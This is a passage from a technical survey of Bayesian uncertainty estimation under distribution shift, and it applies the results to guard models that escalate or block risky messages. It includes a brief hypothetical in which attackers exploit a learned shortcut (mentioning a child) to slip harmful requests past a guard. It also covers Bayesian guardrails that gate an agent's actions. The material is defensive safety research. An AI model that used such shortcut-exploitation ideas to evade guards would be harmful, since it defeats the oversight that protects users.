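Inputs can be corrupted, as when a user makes many spelling mistakes in the painkiller question or a camera takes a blurred picture. The right answer stays the same, so the model should ideally keep giving it and, failing that, become less confident. Inputs can also be of a new kind, such as a question about a drug that didn't exist during training, or a photograph of something that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. The model should abstain on these. The relation between inputs and answers can also change, so that a cue that used to indicate the right answer no longer does. The model should abstain here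 too, but the query may look ordinary.

Researchers long expected averaging over weights to help under distribution shift. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, published what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. According to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), model averaging, and deep ensembles in particular, performed well in that comparison as the shift increased. The 2026 paper still calls it unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging reliably helps, largely because of the results of nearly exact Bayesian averaging.

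### HMC on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues tested their 720 HMC samples on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other damage at five intensities. They used the same 16 corruptions as Ovadia and colleagues and compared HMC with SGLD, a deep ensemble, mean-field variational inference and a single network trained with SGD. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images but the worst on corrupted ones. At high intensities, even the single network beat it. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network. SGLD was the most robust method on average. The results for calibration error were mixed.

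These results led Izmailov and colleagues to suggest that when an approximate Bayesian method does well on corrupted data, it may do so because it approximates the posterior badly.

Lowering the temperature helped in a smaller experiment. The researchers trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the test images. A single network trained with SGD classified nearly 60% of the noisy images correctly, compared with only about 20% for an individual HMC sample at T = 1. Averaging makes up for the weakness of individual samples on clean digits, but it could not on the noisy ones. At T = 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD. The researchers expected the same on CIFAR-10-C but left that test for later.

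*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports less encouraging results from running HMC at T = 0.01 on a small convolutional network. Accuracy rose on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but it improved only marginally over all corruptions and fell substantially on clean images. On MNIST, the lower temperature made results worse for brightened and striped digits. Lowering the temperature therefore seems to help with noise but not with distribution shift in general.

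### Weights that the training data leave free

The follow-up's main contribution is an explanation. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value x is always zero. Let w be the weight that connects one of these pixels to a neuron in the first layer. The pixel contributes wx to the neuron's input, which is zero on every training image whatever w is. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on w. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

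p(all weights | D) = p(other weights | D) × p(w)

The posterior for w is the same as its prior, so each sampled network has a random value of w. Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights shrinks w to zero, because only the penalty depends on w. If a corruption brightens the corner at test time, the single network's output doesn't change, while each sampled network multiplies the new signal by its random value of w.

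A linear classifier shows the size of the effect. Suppose 50 of its input pixels are dark in every training image and the prior variance is 0.2, the value that the HMC study used for its image classifier. A corruption then lights all 50 pixels to an intensity of 1. Each adds its own random weight to the logit (the score that the classifier converts into a probability), so the logit gains a variance of

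50 × 0.2 × 1² = 10

Suppose every sampled classifier gave the clean image a 0.98 probability of being a cat, or a logit of 3.89. With the pixels lit, the logits have the same mean but a standard deviation of about 3.2. The sampled classifiers' average probability for cat falls to about 0.86, while a classifier from ordinary training still gives 0.98. About 11% of the sampled classifiers now give the other label the higher probability, and mutual information rises from zero to about 0.2 nats.

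The example also shows why cooling helps against noise. At temperature T, the variance of a free weight is T times its prior variance, so at T = 0.01 the logit gains a variance of only 0.1 and the model average hardly changes.

In this linear case, the model average loses confidence but keeps the right label, because the random contributions are equally likely to be positive or negative. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues point out that models that are linear in their weights mostly avoid the loss of accuracy seen in deeper networks. For networks with ReLU-like units and bounded weights elsewhere, they prove that once a formerly dark pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's label generally depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image.

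Dark pixels are the simplest case. The same thing happens with any weighted sum of inputs that is constant throughout the training data. If two pixels are always equal, for example, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the difference stays at its prior. It also happens deeper in the network, with the never-activated ReLU units described earlier. This deeper form is probably more relevant to a fine-tuned guard model, since a few thousand labelled messages may leave many internal directions unused.

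### Testing the explanation

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked the mechanism on MNIST. They measured the first-layer weights along the directions in which the training images vary least. These weights had almost exactly the same spread as the prior in the HMC samples, but were close to zero in the single network.

They then added noise to the test images only along chosen directions. With noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation, HMC and the single network were about equally robust. With noise in the 50 directions of least variation, HMC's accuracy fell, while the single network was barely affected. This is their most convincing experiment because the two tests differ only in the direction of the noise.

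The mechanism also predicts that the most harmful corruptions should be those that produce small image patches unlike the ones in training, because a convolutional network applies its first-layer weights to such patches. HMC performed well when digits were shifted sideways, which leaves the patches mostly unchanged, but badly under Gaussian noise, which changes them in every direction.

The table gives accuracies for the fully connected network on MNIST.

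| Test images | Single network | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Mean-field variational inference is more robust than HMC because it is less faithful to the posterior. It fits a separate bell curve to each weight, so it can't represent a posterior that tightly constrains the sum of two weights but not their difference. It can represent an unconstrained weight on a single dark pixel, and in that case it has the same weakness as HMC. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member comes from ordinary training and has weights near zero in the unused directions.

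Other kinds of shift gave similar but not identical results. When the team trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, HMC was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than either the single network or the ensemble. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL-10, another collection of photographs, HMC did better than the single network but clearly worse than the ensemble.

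Very small training sets produce the same effect without any shift, because they leave more directions unused. With 50 training digits, HMC had an accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 66.4% for a single network. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%. Every experiment in the follow-up used small networks, but the earlier ResNet-20 results followed the same pattern.

### Priors, node noise and extra data

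If the prior causes the problem, a better prior might solve it. Heavier-tailed priors didn't. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried several families, and none matched the single network on all corruptions. They then designed a prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, that uses the training inputs (but not their labels):

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing, so the prior variance is only ε. With ε = 0.001, the 50 lit pixels of the linear example would add a variance of 0.05 to the logit instead of 10.

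On CIFAR-10, HMC with this prior was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles in log-likelihood and ECE across the corruptions, but it still did worse than the single network on images with altered contrast. On MNIST, the prior alone helped convolutional networks little, and they needed a second prior that constrains the sum of each filter's weights.

In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) learned a single value for each weight rather than a distribution. They multiplied the signals entering and leaving each neuron by random numbers, whose distribution they also learned. Training with this noise has much the same effect as training on slightly corrupted inputs. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network with low noise to one whose noise started out twice as large. The noisier network had a better NLL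 on clean images and at every level of corruption.

They therefore add a reward of γ times the entropy of the noise to the training objective. This amounts to fitting a Gibbs distribution over the noise variables at temperature 1 + γ. A higher temperature helps in their networks, whereas a lower one helped HMC, probably because their noise multiplies existing signals. A weight that ordinary training has shrunk to zero stays at zero when multiplied by any amount of noise, so the unused directions remain harmless. The drawback is that the engineer chooses the amount of noise through γ, so disagreement among the noisy networks partly measures that choice rather than what the data left undetermined.

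A third option is to add training data that cover the unused directions. In the linear example, suppose the engineer adds 1,000 labelled images in which the 50 pixels are randomly set to +1 or −1. If the classifier is about 98% sure of each image, the added variance falls from 10 to about 2, because the data now constrain the weights. An engineer could also add strange inputs with evenly mixed labels to teach the network to be unsure about them. Both versions require someone to think of the strange inputs first. Trinh and colleagues say they don't train on specific corruptions because they would need such a list.

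### What a system that can abstain needs

Lower accuracy on corrupted images isn't enough to tell whether HMC is worse for a system that can abstain. In the linear example, the lit pixels lowered the model average from 0.98 to 0.86, but they also made the sampled models disagree, which an operator could use as a warning. If the pixels lit up because the camera was pointing at something entirely new, a drop to 0.86 is better than an unchanged 0.98. The EmpCov prior would prevent the loss of accuracy, but it would also remove this warning.

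Some evidence suggests that HMC's extra uncertainty was appropriate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with the small convolutional network, HMC had better log-likelihood and ECE than the single network on average, even though it was less accurate on most corruptions. But under heavy corruption, it was much worse than the deep ensemble on both measures. On images with impulse noise or pixelation at the highest intensity, it was also worse than the single network on both. Comparing the curves of error against answer rate on corrupted images would test more directly whether the extra uncertainty was appropriate.

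Even a perfect uncertainty score couldn't have made up for HMC's lower accuracy on pixelated images. Out of 1,000 such images, the single network gets 690 right, an error rate of 31%, while HMC gets only 440 right. To match that error rate, HMC could answer at most 638 images (440 correctly and 198 wrongly), and a human would have to look at the other 362.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues reject the view that Bayesian networks need only detect unusual inputs. They argue that a good uncertainty estimate shouldn't indicate near-total ignorance about an image that is only slightly unusual. A person can still easily recognise many of these images. The objection is strongest where human review is scarce, but an operator who screens for rare, very dangerous requests might accept many unnecessary escalations.

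### Detecting new kinds of input

An image that belongs to none of the training classes has no correct label, so the experiment tests only whether the system can detect such images. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and mixed its test images with images from either CIFAR-100, which has other classes of similar objects, or SVHN, which consists of house numbers. They scored each image by the confidence of the model average. The table gives the AUROC for telling the CIFAR-10 images from the others.

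| Source of new images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are designed specifically to detect out-of-distribution images, and each needs only one trained network. ODIN rescales the network's scores and slightly alters the image before measuring confidence. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images.

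HMC was slightly better than the ensemble on both sets, but the difference of 0.004 on CIFAR-100 is negligible. On house numbers, both were far behind the dedicated detectors. If the scores of familiar and new images followed two bell curves of equal width, an operator who wanted to catch 95% of the house numbers would have to escalate about 49% of the familiar images with HMC, but only about 4% with the Mahalanobis method. The experiment tested confidence but not mutual information, which might have done better or worse.

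*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning et al., 2021) questions the assumption that sampled networks will disagree about new inputs, and a related paper, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), takes up the same subject. One reason for doubt is that a classifier's likelihood concerns only the probability of labels given inputs, not which inputs are common or strange. Any disagreement among the samples about a strange input is therefore at best a by-product of the architecture and the prior.

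A classifier with one input x, one weight w and logit wx shows how posterior samples can agree far from the training data. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the posterior for w has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. At x = 1, most sampled logits lie between 2 and 4, which gives probabilities between 0.88 and 0.98. At x = 100, most lie between 200 and 400, and every sample gives a probability indistinguishable from 1. The samples no longer disagree, even though the input is a hundred times larger than any in the training data. In the example with dark pixels, the same kind of posterior produced strong disagreement because the new signal came in a direction that the training data had left unconstrained. An operator can't know in advance which of these cases a new kind of query will resemble.

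Some evidence favours Bayesian methods when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and compared five Bayesian detection scores with four non-Bayesian ones. The Bayesian scores did better than their counterparts. This is compatible with HMC's poor accuracy on 50 digits, because weights that the data don't constrain can make predictions less accurate but new inputs easier to detect.

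Combining the approaches may involve a similar trade-off. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* cites a 2025 result by Jordahn and colleagues in which adding the local spread of the posterior to each member of a deep ensemble could improve performance on unfamiliar data but worsen it on familiar data.

### Shortcuts that all the samples share

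Corruptions and new kinds of input change what the network receives. But when the relation between inputs and answers changes, the inputs can look just like the training data, and all the sampled networks can agree on the wrong answer.

Suppose that in a guard's training data, questions about painkiller doses that mention a child usually come from worried parents and are safe. The guard can base its label on this cue or on signs of danger in the rest of the message. The two conflict when a message mentions a child but otherwise looks dangerous. Let θ be the probability that the child cue gives the right label in such a conflict, with a uniform prior. The cue is right in nine out of ten conflicts in training. The table shows what the posterior implies for a new message of this kind.

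| Conflicting messages in training | Average probability that the child cue is right | Standard deviation among samples | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

After release, people with harmful intentions learn that mentioning a child gets a message through, and the cue is now right in only one conflict out of ten. If training had included no conflicting messages, the samples would have disagreed and the operator could have escalated. With 1,000 of them in training, almost every sample puts the probability that a conflicting message is unsafe at about 0.1, when it is actually 0.9. The additional data made the samples agree more closely on a rule that no longer holds. Gillis and Trappenberg state the general principle that with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty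 vanishes. This is desirable if new queries follow the old rule, but it removes the warning if they don't.

The first row of the table may also be too optimistic for real networks. If a cue is perfectly reliable in training, the data can't rule out either way of judging messages (as in the bracket experiment), so the prior and the architecture determine how the samples divide. If the cue is easy for a network to detect, nearly all the samples may rely mainly on it.

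Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this case with Shift-MNIST. Ten added pixels reveal the correct digit in its training images but not in its test images.

| Method | Accuracy, fully connected | NLL, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional | NLL, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7% | 0.527 | 48.6% | 2.206 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 0.527 | 73.0% | 1.041 |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 0.598 | 64.3% | 1.326 |
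| HMC, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 1.146 | 64.4% | 1.450 |

HMC with a Gaussian prior was more accurate than the single network in both architectures, so some of its samples must have relied less on the shortcut. But in the convolutional network, the ensemble did clearly better than HMC. The EmpCov prior, which had helped against noise, made the NLL worse because the added pixels vary a lot in the training data, so this prior allows them large weights. The test was fairly mild because it only removed the shortcut, whereas an attacker would make it indicate the wrong answer.

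### Abstaining on shifted text

In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT, a small language model, to label sentences as simple or complex, using data in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. To test it under distribution shift, they used encyclopedia articles, some in languages absent from the training data, and Spanish news. The average F1 score fell from 0.83 on the original data to 0.68 on the encyclopedia articles and 0.67 on the news.

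On the original data, declining to label the 10% of sentences with the lowest confidence raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. On Catalan and Spanish text from the new sources, abstaining gave smaller and less stable gains, and with some uncertainty scores it made the results worse.

Abstaining helps less after a shift partly because the overall error rate is higher, even if the score picks out equally bad answers. If a system declines 10% of its queries, its accuracy on the rest rises by one-ninth of the difference between the error rate among the declined queries and the overall error rate. Suppose 55% of the declined answers would have been wrong. Accuracy then rises by 4 percentage points if the overall error rate is 19%, but by only 2.6 if it is 32%. The higher error rate can't explain the cases in which abstaining lowered accuracy, where the score must have ranked good answers among the worst.

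The choice of score mattered more after the shift. On the original data, a single network's confidence was among the best scores and required no extra computation. On shifted text, confidence or entropy averaged over 20 passes with dropout performed better. Scores based on distance from the training data were unstable and sometimes harmful, although one of them, the Mahalanobis method, had been the best detector of house numbers. Khallaf and Sharoff also found that scores measuring only disagreement between dropout passes, including mutual information, varied too much to be dependable.

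Dropout is a crude substitute for sampling from the Gibbs distribution, so these results don't show how sampled adapters would rank errors on the same text. The LoRA benchmarks measured calibration instead, and the best method depended on the size of the shift. Lin and colleagues' method was best calibrated on exam subjects far from the training set, and Laplace-LoRA was best calibrated on science questions closer to it. An operator who chooses a method using mildly shifted data may therefore choose the wrong one for a larger shift.

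## Abstaining or escalating on safety-relevant queries

An operator who lets a model answer risks harm if the answer is wrong, while escalating the query means paying for a human review. Weighing that harm against the price of the review gives the probability of error above which the query should go to a human. For dangerous queries, this threshold is far lower than the error rates in most tests of abstention.

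### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

Let p be the probability that answering a query leads to a harmful error, C the cost of that error and r the cost of a review. Answering costs pC on average. Escalating costs r, if the reviewer always gets it right. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

p > r/C

If a review has a loss of 1 and a harmful error has a loss of 1,000, the threshold for review is 0.1%. The painkiller question, with a score of 0.03, should go to a reviewer because letting it through has an expected loss of 30 if the score is accurate. If reviewers miss 20% of the harmful cases, a review removes only 80% of the expected harm, and the threshold rises to 0.125%.

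A guard model can also block a message without escalating it. Suppose wrongly blocking a safe message has a loss of 5. If p is the probability that the message is unsafe, the expected loss is 1,000p for passing it, 5(1 − p) for blocking it and 1 for escalating it. Expected loss is lowest when the model passes messages with p below 0.1%, blocks those with p above 80% and escalates the rest.

The values assigned to the outcomes are also guesses. An operator who puts the harm at 100,000 instead of 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.001%. Review capacity may also be fixed. If the rule selects 50,000 messages a day and the reviewers can read only 2,000, the operator has to pick the 2,000 most dangerous, so the ranking matters more than the exact probabilities.

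With samples from a distribution over weights, p is the average of the probabilities given by the sampled networks. The expected harm is proportional to p, so ten networks that all give 0.2% lead to the same decision as nine that give 0 and one that gives 2%. If the average were reliable, disagreement among the networks would add nothing to this decision. Disagreement is useful as a warning that the average may be wrong, or for choosing which messages to label for further training.

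### What a threshold of 0.1% demands

Suppose ten sampled guards each vote "safe" or "unsafe", and the operator uses the share of "unsafe" votes as the probability. The smallest nonzero share is 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% threshold, so the rule escalates whenever at least one guard votes "unsafe". Ten "safe" votes are weak evidence that the share across the whole Gibbs distribution is below 0.1%. If that share were 10%, ten independent samples would still all vote "safe" 35% of the time.

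Averaging the networks' probabilities removes the gaps between possible values, but the result can still depend on whether the sample includes a rare network that disagrees with the rest. Suppose 99% of the networks give a message a 0.01% probability of being unsafe, and the other 1% give it 50%. The exact model average is 0.51%, five times the threshold. But ten independent samples all miss that 1% of networks 90% of the time, so their average is 0.01% and the message goes through. Consecutive samples from one Langevin run resemble each other, so they miss those networks even more often.

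Checking the error rate among answered queries takes a lot of labelled data. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no error in n answers is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 answered queries with no errors, or about 4,740 with one. A system with a true error rate of 0.05% meets this requirement but has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 answers without an error.

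The labels have to be equally accurate. If annotators mislabel one message in 500, their mistakes alone produce an apparent error rate of 0.2%.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator can choose the threshold from labelled data instead of relying on the model's probabilities. Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe one such method, CIC, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. CIC works with any score that tends to be higher for wrong answers, including mutual information among sampled networks.

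The operator runs the model on a labelled calibration set and records each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer was wrong. For each candidate threshold t, the operator counts the answers with scores up to t and the errors among them, and uses these counts to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The operator then picks the largest threshold whose bound is within the chosen limit.

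The choice of bound matters a great deal. For n accepted answers and a permitted failure probability γ, the Hoeffding bound is

observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur with probability γ. With 10 errors in 500 answers and γ = 0.05, Hoeffding gives a bound of 7.5% and Clopper-Pearson about 3.4%. Certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% requires 2,995 error-free answers with Clopper-Pearson and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding.

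Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance. Dong and Shinnou's proof therefore fixes K thresholds in advance and divides the permitted failure probability among them. With 100 thresholds, certifying an error rate of 0.1% takes about 7,600 answers without an error. Their printed algorithm omits this division and scans every observed score. They justify the omission by fixed-sequence testing, which allows the full failure probability for each threshold if one tests them in a preset order and stops at the first failure. The algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, so the proof doesn't cover it.

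They tested seven language models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, with semantic entropy as the score. To compute it, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the entropy over the groups. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 11.5% of all questions. With a 5% limit and the Clopper-Pearson bound, it answered 72% of the questions, and 4.2% of its answers were wrong. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold at 5% in any of 100 random splits of the data. The strictest limit they tried, 5%, is fifty times the 0.1% threshold.

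The guarantee limits the chance that the method returns an unsafe threshold, and returning no threshold counts as a success. It doesn't imply that a threshold, once found, is probably safe. On CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B had no acceptable threshold at the 5% error limit in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the average test error was 5.5%, above the limit.

The method also controls an average, whereas the cost rule applies to each query. Suppose a guard accepts 10,000 messages, of which 9,500 each have a 0.01% probability of being harmful and 500 each have a 1.5% probability. The average is about 0.08%, so the set meets a limit of 0.1%. Yet reviewing the 500 riskier messages would cost 500 and prevent an expected harm of 7,500.

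Finally, the guarantee assumes that calibration and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If requests disguised in a new way get past the guard after release and make up 0.5% of the accepted messages, the error rate is at least five times the certified limit. The operator can recalibrate on recent traffic, but only after someone has noticed and labelled the new requests.

Within these limits, an uncertainty estimate from a distribution over weights only has to be higher for errors than for correct answers, and it doesn't have to be calibrated.

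### Errors that come with high confidence

Errors are hardest to rank correctly when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these errors in *The Alignment Paradox*, using 22,267 factual questions and five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each pair had a base model and a version that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and called an error confident if this was at least 0.95.

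The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061. The post-trained models also gave more correct answers with high confidence, but their confident errors rose by a much larger factor. For Qwen3-8B, the share of errors among confident answers rose from about 3% to about 26%. Part of the increase came from the chat format, since the ratio of post-trained to base errors shrank when both versions received plain prompts. The exact ratios are uncertain because the counts for the same base model vary between tables.

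They then tested whether other signals could separate 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers for each of two post-trained models. One was self-consistency, which is how often ten sampled answers to the same question agree.

| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Mean token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the final layer's token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.732 |

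Self-consistency was close to chance because the models tended to repeat the same false name. Semantic entropy did no better on post-trained models, with an AUROC of 0.51 compared with 0.78 on base models. The entropy of the token probabilities was the best of the signals that need no training, but to catch 95% of the confident errors with it, an operator would also have to withhold 85% of Mistral's correct answers and 76% of Qwen's.

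Withholding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. A perfect ranking would have withheld only wrong answers, raising both above 92%. More than a fifth of the remaining answers were wrong, about 200 times the rate the cost rule allows.

The same kind of score did better in other experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used semantic entropy to withhold answers from three models on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 59.5% when they used the probability of the answer. They ranked all the answers, including many with visibly low confidence, while Huang and colleagues kept only the confident ones. Semantic entropy can therefore work well overall but still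 miss the errors that a confidence threshold misses.

Zhang and colleagues also separate two ways in which a method can reduce errors. If the original model has error rate r₀ and the system answers a share a of the questions, its error rate is

error = r₀/a − G_ans − ((1 − a)/a) × G_dis

G_ans is the number of answers the method corrects minus the number it makes wrong, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. For Mistral in the test above, r₀ is 25.4%, a is 80% and no answer changes, so an error rate of 22.3% implies a G_dis of about 38%, which means most of the withheld answers were correct. Model averaging can change the answers as well as the ranking, so the final error rate alone doesn't show whether disagreement among the networks helped.

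Huang and colleagues resampled text from one fixed set of weights, so their results don't rule out that sampling weights would work better. A single model may repeat one false name ten times, while a model from another fine-tuning run gives a different false name. Since the overconfidence grows during post-training, a distribution over the weights that change at this stage includes at least part of its source. But all the runs would share the pretrained model's gaps in knowledge and an objective that rewards confident answers. Repeating the detection test with ten separately sampled adapters would show which effect is stronger.

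### Weight samples in text generation and reward models

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, used weight uncertainty to choose among written answers and to decide when to give none. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples several answers and returns the one most similar to the others. Daheim and colleagues extend it by sampling the answers from several networks. The system returns the answer y′ with the highest value of

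average over networks w of [average over answers y from network w of u(y, y′)]

where u measures how similar two answers are. If the highest value is low, the system abstains.

Suppose u is 1 when two answers give the same maximum dose and 0 otherwise, and that one sampled network always outputs 4 grams while another always outputs 10. Sampling repeatedly from either network alone gives an average similarity of 1, which looks like certainty. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives 0.5. Because u compares meanings, the method also doesn't need to add up the probabilities of every possible wording.

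Comparing every answer with every other takes (MH)² comparisons for M networks with H answers each, or 1,600 for four networks with ten answers each. Comparing answers only within each network's own set reduces this to MH², or 400. Daheim and colleagues report that weight uncertainty helps in deciding when to abstain, and that the quality of the chosen answers rises with the diversity of the networks' predictions. They obtain their posterior from variational learning, not from Langevin dynamics.

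Reward models are another place where uncertainty could trigger a review. A reward model gives each response a score r, and developers use the scores to train chatbots towards responses that people prefer. The usual model of preferences is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating an uncertainty u for each response's score r, including ensembles and Bayesian approximations. Each response gets an interval r ± βu, and a comparison counts as confident only if the intervals don't overlap. With scores of 2.0 and 1.2 and a half-width βu of 0.5 for each, the intervals overlap, and a developer could ask a human to compare the responses. The evaluation counts confident mistakes separately from unconfident ones, and an operator needs that information to decide on escalation.

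Model size and the choice of starting model affected performance most in these experiments. Earlier studies mostly started from general pretrained models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that most would have done better with one already tuned for scoring responses. For a guard model, choosing a better base model may likewise improve performance more than choosing a better sampler. Like the strength of the penalty in a local Gibbs distribution, the factor β lets the developer set the width of the intervals.

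Neither work tests Langevin samples on the kind of query a guard model handles. Sahin and colleagues applied Langevin sampling to language models, but they compared accuracy and calibration on science questions and medical scans. None of these experiments shows whether disagreement among Langevin samples identifies the dangerous messages that a single guard model would let through.

### Probes and cascades

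An alternative that needs much less compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while it processes a query. Huang and colleagues trained logistic regressions to tell confident errors from confident correct answers, using 4,000 labelled examples and testing on held-out examples. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the layer and the version of Mistral-7B. The comparison of detectors used different versions, so the gain over token entropy is only approximate. The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled errors, which the entropy score did not use.

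Zhang and colleagues combined a probe with ordinary training for accuracy. When models answered the same share of questions, this approach had an average error 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train the model itself to abstain. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but a probe refitted afterwards largely kept its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. An operator who updates a guard model should therefore refit the probe and choose the threshold again.

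Probes are well suited to the first stage of a cascade, where a check that takes little compute runs on every message and decides which ones go to a stronger classifier. Suppose that 10,000 of a million messages are unsafe, and a probe flags 95% of these and 5% of the safe ones. The stronger classifier then processes 59,000 messages. If it flags 95% of the unsafe messages among them and 1% of the safe ones, 9,520 go to humans. The system lets through 975 unsafe messages, just under 0.1% of the messages it passes.

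These detection rates are hypothetical and demanding. If scores for safe and unsafe messages followed two bell curves of equal width, the probe would need an AUROC of about 0.99 to reach them. With an AUROC of 0.82, the best value in the experiment on confident errors, it would have to flag 64% of the safe messages to catch 95% of the unsafe ones.

A cascade could also make sampled networks practical to run. Running ten sampled guards on every message takes ten million passes, while running them only on the 59,000 flagged messages takes 590,000. A single stronger classifier could be used at that stage instead. The sampled guards could not catch the 500 unsafe messages that the probe had let through.

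### Bayesian guardrails

Some researchers want to use a posterior to limit the risk from AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would generate theories that explain the available data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a chosen tolerance.

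*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for judging each action by its highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. A theory here is a complete account of how the data arise that also gives a probability of harm for each action. One theory is true, but nobody knows which, and averaging over the posterior can understate the danger if the true theory has a low posterior probability.

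Suppose three theories explain who sends the painkiller question and what happens if the chatbot answers.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all senders are parents | 0.90 | 0.01% |
| A few senders are at risk | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| Many senders are at risk | 0.02 | 20% |

The average probability of harm is 0.42%. The cautious rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. At α = 0.01, the rule keeps the third theory and the estimate is 20%. At α = 0.05, the rule drops that theory and the estimate falls to 0.1%. An α that is too high can therefore make the cautious rule's estimate of harm lower than the average.

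The guarantee depends on how far the posterior probability of the true theory can fall. Data generated by the true theory can lower this probability by chance, but Bengio and colleagues show that its inverse never rises on average. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. Any theory with a posterior probability above α is in the plausible set, because the posterior probabilities add up to one. So if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least the true probability of harm.

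This result holds even if the data are dependent or their distribution changes over time. It requires the true theory to be on a countable list and to have a prior probability above zero. The system must also have the exact posterior and a usable definition of harm, and be able to find the most pessimistic plausible theory for each action before the agent takes it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where they could meet these requirements. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An action's reward was the number of its features that appeared in a hidden list, plus zero-mean random noise. If a reward exceeded a set level, the system exploded and the episode ended. There were only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the researchers could compute the posterior exactly. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

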